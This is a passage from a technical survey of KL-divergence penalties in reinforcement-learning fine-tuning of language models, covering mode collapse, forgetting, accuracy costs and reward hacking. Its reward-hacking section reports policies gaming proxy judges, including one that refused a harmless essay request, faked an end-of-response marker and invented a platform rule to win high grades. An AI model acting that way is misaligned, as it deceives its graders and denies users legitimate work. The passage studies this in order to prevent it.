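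Dymetman tested the idea on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. He trained a policy that chooses each token based only on the one before it. Its choice of the last token therefore can't depend directly on the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model. There are only 27 possible sequences, so he could compute every gradient exactly.

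At β = 0.5, the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01 it put 99.6% there. The other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered model, had almost disappeared. Training from eight different random base models gave the same pattern.

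The limits of this network explain only part of the collapse. A policy that picks its first token at random and then copies it twice would always succeed while still using all three repeated sequences. Its divergence could be as low as about 1.7 nats, which is lower than that of a policy that always writes 000, so it scores better under the penalised objective at every β. The network can approximate this policy as closely as needed, so the final collapse from three sequences to one must come from the path that gradient ascent took.

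Dymetman found a similar effect even in a network that can represent the filtered model. Training at a small β collapsed when it started from the base model, because the early gradient towards higher success was so steep. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that lowering the penalty in stages may help.

His alternatives also have a drawback. Among the policies this restricted network can represent, the one closest to the filtered model in forward KL succeeds only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. He presents collapse in large language models as a qualitative prediction, and the toy experiment doesn't show how much they collapse.

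### Whether the objective itself favours one answer

A better network or optimiser might not restore variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings even the exact optimum concentrates on a single high-reward region. An earlier version of the work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), derives this by comparing two outputs under the tilted distribution:

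ln[ π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) ] = ln[ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

If the base model gives two outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With graded rewards, a weak penalty therefore leaves nearly all the probability on the output with the highest reward, even if the next best is almost as good.

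If the rewards are equal, as with two correct answers under a verifier, the last term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the base model. No choice of β therefore makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds if the penalty uses the forward KL, which reverses the order of the two distributions.

The equal-reward case counts as collapse by one standard but not by another. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. If the base model writes one correct answer nine times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio, so it isn't diverse by their definition. Dymetman would consider the same policy ideal, since it preserves everything about the base model except its mistakes.

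Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good outputs. In each batch, it selects an anchor z, the output most probable under the base model among those that score above a threshold. Every output y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β × [ ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) ]

Good outputs that are rarer under the base model get a larger bonus. This bonus exactly cancels the differences in their base-model probabilities, so all good outputs are equally probable at the optimum.

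Giving every correct answer equal probability requires extra divergence. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 9% and 1%. The filtered model has a divergence of 2.3 nats, while a policy that gives each answer half the time has 2.8. For long texts, the exact optimum could also be undesirable, because there are usually far more improbable ways to write a correct solution than probable ones. Making them all equally likely could put most of the probability on text the base model would hardly ever write.

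GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned full reward if it was in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, across a range of β values and random seeds. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The exact optimum under the ordinary penalty would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model almost never wrote one of the numbers, the training process must have caused some of the collapse.

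The gains were less clear on creative questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and tested it with another, sampling ten answers per question. MARA scored 1.45 with the reverse KL and 1.60 with the forward KL, against 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. It produced 4.1 distinct kinds of answer per question with the reverse KL and 4.6 with the forward KL. GRPO and the untrained model both produced 4.0, so ordinary training had caused little loss of distinct answers for MARA to reverse. MARA did not improve on GRPO in a measure of variety in meaning.

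In a drug-design test with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. However, MARA scored lower on a measure of broad structural variety, with 59 compared with REINVENT's 67.

### RL's Razor and forgetting

The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning falls short of the best trade-off, but it does well compared with supervised fine-tuning. It tends to settle on solutions close to the base model, a tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor.

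Besides the small Qwen model, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. They ran each method dozens of times under different settings. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

At equal accuracy on the new task, models lost much more of their old skills with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses in old skills.

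To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues designed a smaller experiment that they could run to convergence. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Afterwards, they measured how well it still recognised clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many policies could reach full accuracy.

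In this toy experiment, the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, so the result doesn't depend much on the order of the distributions. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

The researchers then constructed the training labels that gave full accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's trade-off. Both results indicate that forgetting depends on the distribution the network learns, regardless of the training algorithm.

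Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on the model's own outputs and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry questions to separate the effects of these differences. A version of reinforcement learning that reinforced only correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from wrong answers written by another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to be what keeps the divergence low.

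They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully successful policy if the set of available policies is convex. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's outputs for correctness and fitting the policy to what remains. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. For example, the table policy above satisfies the convexity condition, but gradient ascent drives it towards one correct output instead of the filtered model.

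The experimental findings are compatible because the two groups of researchers compare reinforcement learning with different things. Shenfeld and colleagues compare it with training on someone else's answers, which can move a model far from its starting point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare it with the best possible distribution. A method can do better than the first and still fall well short of the second. In the digit experiment, for example, reinforcement learning forgot less than ordinary supervised training but more than training on the minimum-divergence labels.

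The length of training may matter too. In the table example, almost all the wasted divergence appears after the success rate passes 90%. Shenfeld and colleagues turned to the digit experiment partly because training large language models to convergence with reinforcement learning takes too much compute to do easily, so their language models may have stopped before much collapse occurred. If forward KL also predicts forgetting in long runs, a language model trained until it gives only a few answers should lose more of its old skills than their models did, because its forward KL would be large.

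## Experiments: what a KL limit costs in reasoning accuracy

With a verifier, a weak KL penalty should in theory reduce accuracy by almost nothing. But training falls short of the theoretical optimum, so researchers can measure the actual loss only by training the same model with and without a limit. When they have done this with a fairly strong penalty, the model has improved much less in mathematics than it did without one.

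### The same training with and without a penalty

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, each with and without a reverse KL penalty (β = 0.04). They measured pass@4 on unseen MATH problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

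With GRPO, the smaller model's score rose from 41% to 61% without the penalty but only to 51% with it. But the penalty protected other abilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score fell from 48.9% to 35.0% without the penalty and only to 48.0% with it. The 13.9-point fall is much larger than the forgetting Shenfeld and colleagues saw in their unpenalised runs.

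The penalty also largely preserved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and measured the model's confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. When a well-calibrated model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer is right about 90% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 for the base model, 0.21 after training without the penalty, and 0.13 after training with it.

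To find the source of the damage, Li and colleagues trained the 3B model on only its above-average outputs or only its below-average ones. With the above-average outputs, the MATH score reached 50% without the penalty and 45% with it. With the below-average outputs, the score fell to 29% without the penalty but only to 40% with it. So the penalty limited learning from successes but prevented most of the damage from punishing failures. They attribute this damage to the verifier's score applying equally to every token, so that training punishes the sound steps in a wrong answer along with the mistake.

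The penalty reduced accuracy less on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base models already scored 79% and 85%, and the penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On MATH it lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points. This pattern is consistent with the theory, since harder problems require more divergence, but the theory doesn't explain the size of the loss.

### Replacing the unbounded penalty

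Li and colleagues blame the way reverse KL treats tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. The penalty pushes against the token with strength β × (ln ρ + 1), which grows without limit as the base probability approaches zero, even though a new line of reasoning may need such tokens.

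Their alternative, the skew reverse KL, compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the base model:

Σ π ln[ π / ( απ + (1 − α)π₀ ) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The mixture always contains at least α times the policy's own probability, so the logarithm can never exceed ln(1/α). With α = 0.8, that is 0.22. If the policy raises a token from one in 10,000 to 50%, the ordinary coefficient is 9.5 and the skewed one is 0.22. Multiplying by β = 0.04 gives 0.38 and 0.009.

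The table gives the results, in per cent, for all six pairs of model and algorithm. The 7B base model scored 49.8% on MATH and 56.4% on TruthfulQA.

| Model and algorithm | MATH, no penalty | MATH, reverse KL | MATH, skewed KL | TruthfulQA, no penalty | TruthfulQA, reverse KL | TruthfulQA, skewed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 61.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 |
| 3B, DAPO | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.2 | 31.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
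| 3B, GSPO | 70.1 | 59.0 | 69.3 | 30.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 72.4 | 60.2 | 69.9 | 41.2 | 57.6 | 55.7 |
| 7B, DAPO | 76.1 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| 7B, GSPO | 79.8 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 40.1 | 55.0 | 54.8 |

The ordinary penalty kept between 46% and 64% of the improvement on MATH, while the skewed penalty kept about 90% or more. The skewed penalty also preserved nearly as much of the TruthfulQA score as the ordinary one did, so the form of a penalty can matter as much as its weight.

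Reverse KL discourages exploring unlikely tokens, but Li and colleagues go too far when they write that it forbids this. GRPO rescales its scores so that the reward term is typically around 1, while the penalty on a token that has become 5,000 times more probable is 0.38. They also tested only one non-zero β, so a weaker ordinary penalty might have done as well as the skewed one.

The skewed penalty never exceeds 0.22 nats at any one token, even if the policy always chooses a token that the base model would almost never write. The total penalty can therefore stay low even if the policy behaves completely differently at one decisive token, which is a drawback when the penalty is used to limit behaviour.

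### Why the loss is larger than the theory predicts

At β = 0.04, the exactly optimal policy would almost always solve even a problem the base model solves once in a million attempts. The ten-point loss must therefore come from the training process or the network's limits.

One likely cause is that the reward term often vanishes. When every sampled answer to a question gets the same score, GRPO has no above-average outputs to reinforce, so only the penalty remains. The penalty then works against habits, such as checking intermediate results, that the model learned on other questions and might have needed on this one. The theory leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

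A KL penalty could also just slow learning, in which case longer training would close the accuracy gap. Evidence is limited, but *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes long GRPO runs in which a penalty weight of 0.04 delayed training collapse and still gave substantially lower accuracy.

### Mixing in earlier training data instead

Developers who want to preserve a model's other skills can keep training it on the kind of text that taught those skills. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a KL penalty in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They built a 0.76-billion-parameter model from scratch, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems for 12,000 updates. Some runs used KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Others had no penalty but took between 0.2% and 5% of their training tokens from a mix of web text, code, mathematics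 and reasoning, with the same composition as the data in the last stage of pre-training.

The strongest penalty substantially reduced both mathematical accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Stronger penalties slowed the rise in the model's prediction error on held-out text from that last stage, but none combined good mathematical accuracy with the retention that mixing achieved. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, for the runs without a penalty. MMLU tests broad knowledge, SciQ tests science, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

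| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | SciQ | HumanEval+ | Change in held-out loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 17.8 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| No mixing | 16.8 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 15.2 | +0.074 |
| 0.5% mixed in | 16.8 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 62.0 | 12.0 | −0.087 |
| 5% mixed in | 16.9 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 65.1 | 10.9 | −0.147 |

Mixing lowered accuracy by at most two points on GSM8K and did not lower it on MATH-500. All five mixtures scored higher on MMLU than any of the penalised runs. The main drop was in programming, where mixing removed the three-point gain on HumanEval+ that mathematical training had produced. Ending the mixing halfway through training recovered most of the lost programming accuracy, but held-out loss improved less.

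The comparison favours mixing in one respect, because the mixed runs received new text of the same kind as the held-out text. That extra data can lower the loss below the base model's, whereas a penalty can at best keep it the same. Still, the mixed models moved away from the base model and got better at many of its old tasks, so a model can keep its skills without staying close to the base model. The penalty also applied only to answers to mathematics problems, the same weakness that Luo and colleagues had identified.

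The loss predicted at the exact optimum is again much smaller than the measured loss. Song and colleagues' reward term maximises ln q, where q is the success rate on each prompt. At the optimum, this raises the log-odds of success by 1/(βq), at least as much as the 1/β under an ordinary reward. In practice, this small model failed most of the test problems with or without a penalty.

### A limit measured from a teacher

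In a third comparison, a hard limit seems to reduce accuracy very little. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in the same kind of problem. Accuracy was 76.24% with plain GRPO and 76.14% with the hard limit.

Zimmer and colleagues study distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, and they measure the limit from the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, rather than from the base model. For each token the student writes, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it. The average of these values must stay below a threshold d at every point in the answer. An answer that breaks this rule gets a penalty of 20 instead of the usual reward of 0 or 1.

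The researchers compared the KL limit with a soft penalty, which lowers the reward by λ times the student's KL divergence from the teacher. They argue that a soft penalty lets a student make up for one absurd step with many tokens of safe, predictable text. In one example, a student trained with GRPO wrongly computed 4.7619, then rounded it to the correct answer, 5.

The table shows the results on GSM-Symbolic as percentages. An answer satisfies the constraint if its average cost never exceeds ln 2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. An answer is sound if it is correct and a larger language model found no reasoning error in it.

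| Training | Accuracy | Constraint satisfied | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limit | 76.24 | 1.00 | 64.36 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.1 | 66.68 | 84.32 | 58.66 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.01 | 70.68 | 83.80 | 61.04 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.001 | 74.08 | 0.00 | 64.02 |
| Hard limit, d = ln 4 | 76.14 | 83.88 | 65.82 |
| Hard limit, d = ln 2 | 72.96 | 60.44 | 63.06 |

The hard limit at ln 4 matches GRPO's accuracy and satisfies the constraint about as often as soft penalties of 0.1 and 0.01 do. It is 9.5 points more accurate than the 0.1 penalty and 5.5 points more accurate than the 0.01 penalty, which is the fairer comparison. On MATH with Qwen, the advantage shrinks to 2 points. With a Llama student, the 0.1 penalty is only 0.2 points less accurate than GRPO and satisfies the constraint more often than the hard limit does.

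The limit is also less strict than "hard" suggests. The students obeyed the rule almost always in training but only about 80% of the time on test problems in the better settings. Oddly, the student trained at the stricter threshold of ln 2 met that threshold less often than the one trained at ln 4. The rule also loosens as an answer grows, because a late token can use the allowance that earlier tokens left over. With d = ln 4, the hundredth token could use as much as 139 nats if the teacher had been certain of the first 99.

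Breaking the constraint didn't usually mean bad reasoning, either. Only 1% of GRPO's answers satisfied it, yet 84% of its correct answers had sound reasoning, compared with 86% under the hard limit. On this test, the constraint therefore mostly measured something other than logical error, perhaps style.

Keeping the student close to a teacher is quite different from keeping it close to the base model. The untrained student scored 0% on this test, possibly in part because it did not use the required answer format, while the teacher scored 82%. On a prompt that the teacher solves 82% of the time, the KL divergence from the teacher to a policy that always succeeds can be as little as ln(1/0.82), or about 0.2 nats. The same policy could be very far from the untrained student. Staying near a model that already succeeds raises the student's reward, so the result does not show that a tight limit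 around a weak base model would sacrifice little reward.

### When the cost is small, and what remains uncertain

Very small KL penalties seem to have little effect on accuracy. In *iGRPO* (2026), small weights, the lowest of them 0.0001, changed accuracy so little that the researchers chose zero for simplicity. The large losses appeared at weights of 0.04 and 0.1. These weights are only loosely comparable because each algorithm scales its reward term differently.

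A stronger penalty can even give a higher score when training does harm. *Where to Look* (2026) describes a model that must move through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. It succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO, 15.0% after GRPO at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty prevented more of the damage, and training without a penalty would have been worse than not training.

A lower learning rate also slows a model's drift, and a rate that suits unpenalised training may not suit other runs. A fair comparison would therefore tune the rate separately for each penalty. Song and colleagues used a single rate for all their penalised and unpenalised runs, and Zimmer and colleagues used a single rate for the different methods they compared.

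Even penalties with the same name can push a model in different directions. Song and colleagues charge each sampled token e^u − u − 1, where u is the log-probability under the base model minus that under the policy. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this equals the reverse KL. But training differentiates the charge while holding the sampled tokens fixed, which gives

(1 − e^u) × ∇ ln π

The 1 contributes zero on average, and the factor e^u turns an average over the policy's tokens into one over the base model's. This leaves the gradient of the forward KL at each token. The penalty formula that Li and colleagues give has the gradient of the reverse KL instead, so the two studies may not have tested the same restraint.

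None of these experiments measures the highest accuracy achievable under a fixed limit on KL divergence from the base model. They show that common penalties can substantially reduce accuracy in ordinary training, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They don't show whether a better algorithm could match the accuracy of the unpenalised runs at the divergence where the penalised runs ended.

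### Solutions gained and lost

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the base model whether or not developers impose a limit. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models and their trained versions the same questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. A question counts as gained if only the trained model ever solves it, and as lost if only the base model does.

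All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with an unusually long training run, solved 48 questions that its base model did not and failed 175 that its base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. The changes were small for larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23. Another gained 16 and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

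The trained models were nevertheless far more reliable on a single attempt. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts, against 12% for its base model, though both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a puzzle about counting legs, the same version succeeded on 28% of single attempts, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts at each question, the base model solved 40% of the questions and the ProRL model 30%.

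If training had changed nothing, sampling alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance cannot explain 48 against 175.

The KL penalty doesn't explain the losses well either. ProRL used one, although its developers also reset the reference model from time to time. DAPO normally has none, and losses grew during DAPO training too. After 30 steps of DAPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 on a set of olympiad problems. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and say that finding the cause would require changing one component at a time.

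The exact optimum under a KL penalty never lowers the success rate on any prompt, so in theory, losing a question the base model could solve is a sign of inefficient training. But a KL limit does little to prevent such losses. If the base model solves a question 1% of the time, a policy can stop solving it altogether at a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats. In one comparison that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with both methods, DAPO reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on four of six tests, while supervised training reduced it on none.

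### Whether training finds new solutions

Short RL runs often do little more than make a model choose its most likely answers more consistently. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), 150 steps of GRPO raised a small Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.8% to 51.4%. Most of that gain was available without training. At a lower sampling temperature, which favours more probable tokens, the untrained model reached 51.5% and the trained one 55.7%.

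Other experiments have found that training can make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made a noticeable fraction of them solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved, so the gain did not show in the total. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight samples raised the number solved within 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests.

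In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Later training therefore made the model more reliable without further widening the range of problems it could solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results: learning hard problems extends a model's range but also makes it forget easy ones. The gain is visible on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting hides it in heavily trained areas.

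Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, argue that reverse KL keeps models within the base model's range, and propose a forward KL penalty instead. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, a model trained with reverse KL solved 25% of the 2024 problems and 17% of the 2025 problems. Their full method, which also adjusts the reference distribution according to reward, solved 35% and 48%.

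Training with reverse KL thus still found new solutions, though the alternative found more. The evidence is thin, because each year's test has about 30 problems and only a few of them were unsolved. Forward KL alone gave mixed results, scoring higher than reverse KL on the full 2025 test and lower on the 2024 test. The experiments also included no run without a penalty. A problem that a model fails 2,048 times may still have a success rate of 0.1%, in which case always solving it requires a KL of only 6.9 nats.

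When the base model has a negligible chance of solving a problem, training has no correct sample to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems can get around this, because the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of completing its steps.

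Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the success rate becomes 11%, which is high enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to work. Solving the problem every time still requires moving about 16 nats from the original base model, so the rough ceiling of 14 nats for outcome-based training would rule it out.

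## Experiments: whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking and loss of safety

A KL penalty that lowers accuracy may still be worth using if it stops a policy from exploiting errors in its reward or from losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. To detect exploitation, researchers need a second score that they trust more than the training reward. Human judgements would be best but cost too much at the scale required, so most experiments treat a stronger model's scores as the ground truth.

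### The penalty as early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this set-up well before reasoning models existed. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons, then trained GPT-3 models with PPO against a proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

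The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A policy five times larger peaked at almost the same divergence.

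Those runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one and varied its weight, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalised runs followed the same gold curve and settled at a lower divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same point would have done as well.

The tilted distribution suggests why. Changing β moves the optimal policy along a single path, from the base model towards the outputs that the proxy scores highest, and the best policy under a hard KL budget lies on the same path. Neither a KL penalty nor a hard budget can therefore raise the gold score above its peak on that path. Both can prevent the decline after the peak, but developers have to know where the peak is, and finding it requires the gold score, which they usually lack.

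Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the base model even without a penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Language models as judges

When no program can check an answer, developers now often ask a language model to grade it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-score experiment with such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The independent judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The training judge was Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned to predict those grades without reasoning first. The researchers trained the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO.

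The training judge agreed closely with the independent judge on existing answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, up from 0.42 before fine-tuning. But most policies trained against judges of this kind without a KL penalty eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their training judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

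The researchers then tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at all five. Policies trained at weights above 0.01 still earned high grades from the training judge, and the penalty did not measurably improve the independent judge's grades. Liu and colleagues show these results as learning curves without listing a final grade for each weight, so the weights may still differ slightly.

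A rough calculation shows how weak these penalties are. Suppose an exploit earns a 9 from the training judge where an honest answer earns a 7. If β = 0.1 applies to the whole output, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(2/0.1), or about 485 million. A base model that used the exploit once in 100 million outputs would then use it about 83% of the time. This happens even without heavy-tailed errors, since the grades stop at 9. GRPO rescales the grades, so the figures are only indicative. At β = 1 the factor would be only 7.4, but the same limit would apply to a genuine improvement of two grades.

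The same researchers also trained policies against judges that reason before grading. These policies also earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b, but the Llama policy did it by deception. Asked for a short essay on habits and success, it refused, wrote a false end-of-response marker, invented a platform rule banning the request, and praised its own refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. These runs had no KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have helped. They also weaken the method of testing, because a policy can exploit the gold judge too, which makes a high gold score poor evidence that a policy isn't reward hacking. A fall in the gold score is still good evidence that it is.

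### Limiting distance and limiting direction

If a KL penalty only determines how far a model moves along the path set by the reward, a better outcome requires a different path. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which changes the path by relying less on some of the reward model's scores.

Ono and colleagues argue that reward hacking often happens because the reward model scores an output on the wrong side of its group's average, so GRPO reinforces what it should discourage, or the reverse. They therefore ask how small a change to the reward model would move the output's score to the other side of the average.

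A typical reward model converts an output into a list of numbers, its features h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let A be the output's score minus the group's average, and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector δ changes A by δ · (h − h̄). The shortest change that brings A to zero has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

An output with unusual features can have a small Δ even if its score is high. SignCert-PO multiplies each A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. With ε = 0.5, an output with A = 1 and a feature distance of 1 has Δ = 1 and keeps half its weight. An output with the same A but a feature distance of 4 has Δ = 0.25 and gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less probable. SignCert-PO resets ε for every batch so that a chosen share of the outputs, between 10% and 50%, have a Δ below ε.

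The experiments compared the method with Dr. GRPO, a common GRPO variant, on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a gold model preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
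| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Most of the 39-point gap in the first row appeared after Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and began to decline. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and stayed close to that level, so stopping each run at its peak would have cut the gap to about 6 points. The researchers also used the gold model to choose each method's settings, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

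In tests of Dr. GRPO on Pythia 1B with KL weights up to 0.2, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the base model but also limited how much it could improve, and none matched SignCert-PO's best gold score. However, SignCert-PO does not replace the penalty, since the gold score collapsed under both methods when the KL weight was only 0.001.

Ono and colleagues describe the KL penalty as controlling how far the policy moves, and SignCert-PO as controlling which directions it moves in. Suppose the base model gives two summaries the same low probability, and the reward model scores both highly, one because it is good and the other because of a quirk. Raising either summary's probability to 10% increases the KL penalty by the same amount. SignCert-PO can treat them differently if the quirk occurs alongside unusual features. Neither method will detect the error if the reward model is confidently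 wrong about an ordinary-looking output.

The divergences in this experiment were also very large. With a KL weight of 0.01, Dr. GRPO's gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. A hard limit at that divergence would have protected the quality of the summaries but ruled out almost no behaviour.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) change the reward in another way. They assume that the proxy's scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of at most δ. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy for the corrected scores.

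For example, if three answers have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5, ordinary training without a penalty would put all the probability on the top answer. The policy with the least regret gives 60% to the top answer, 40% to the second and none to the third. In practice, the researchers approximate this policy by adding a bonus to the scores of sampled outputs. The best gold score during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret, reached 0.79.

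Their method has no KL penalty, but it uses the divergence to decide how far to distrust the reward model. The justification is a general inequality. For any λ above zero,

average error ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E₀[ exp(λ × error) ] ]

where the left side averages the size of the reward model's error over the policy's outputs, and E₀ averages over the base model's. The last term doesn't change during training, so only the divergence can loosen the bound. This is the formal case for watching KL when a reward model might be wrong. The protection is weak against rare errors, though, just as a KL limit is weak against rare harmful acts.

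### A case where safety survived

Cho and colleagues argue that training with a verifier can improve reasoning without weakening a model's refusals. They support this with a bound on how much safety can change and with tests on eight trained models.

For the bound, they divide a prompt's possible outputs into paths, and assume that each path has a fixed probability g of leading to a correct answer and a fixed probability s of being safe. They also assume that training reaches the tilted distribution, which here weights each path by w = exp(g/β). The safety rate then changes by at most

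|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

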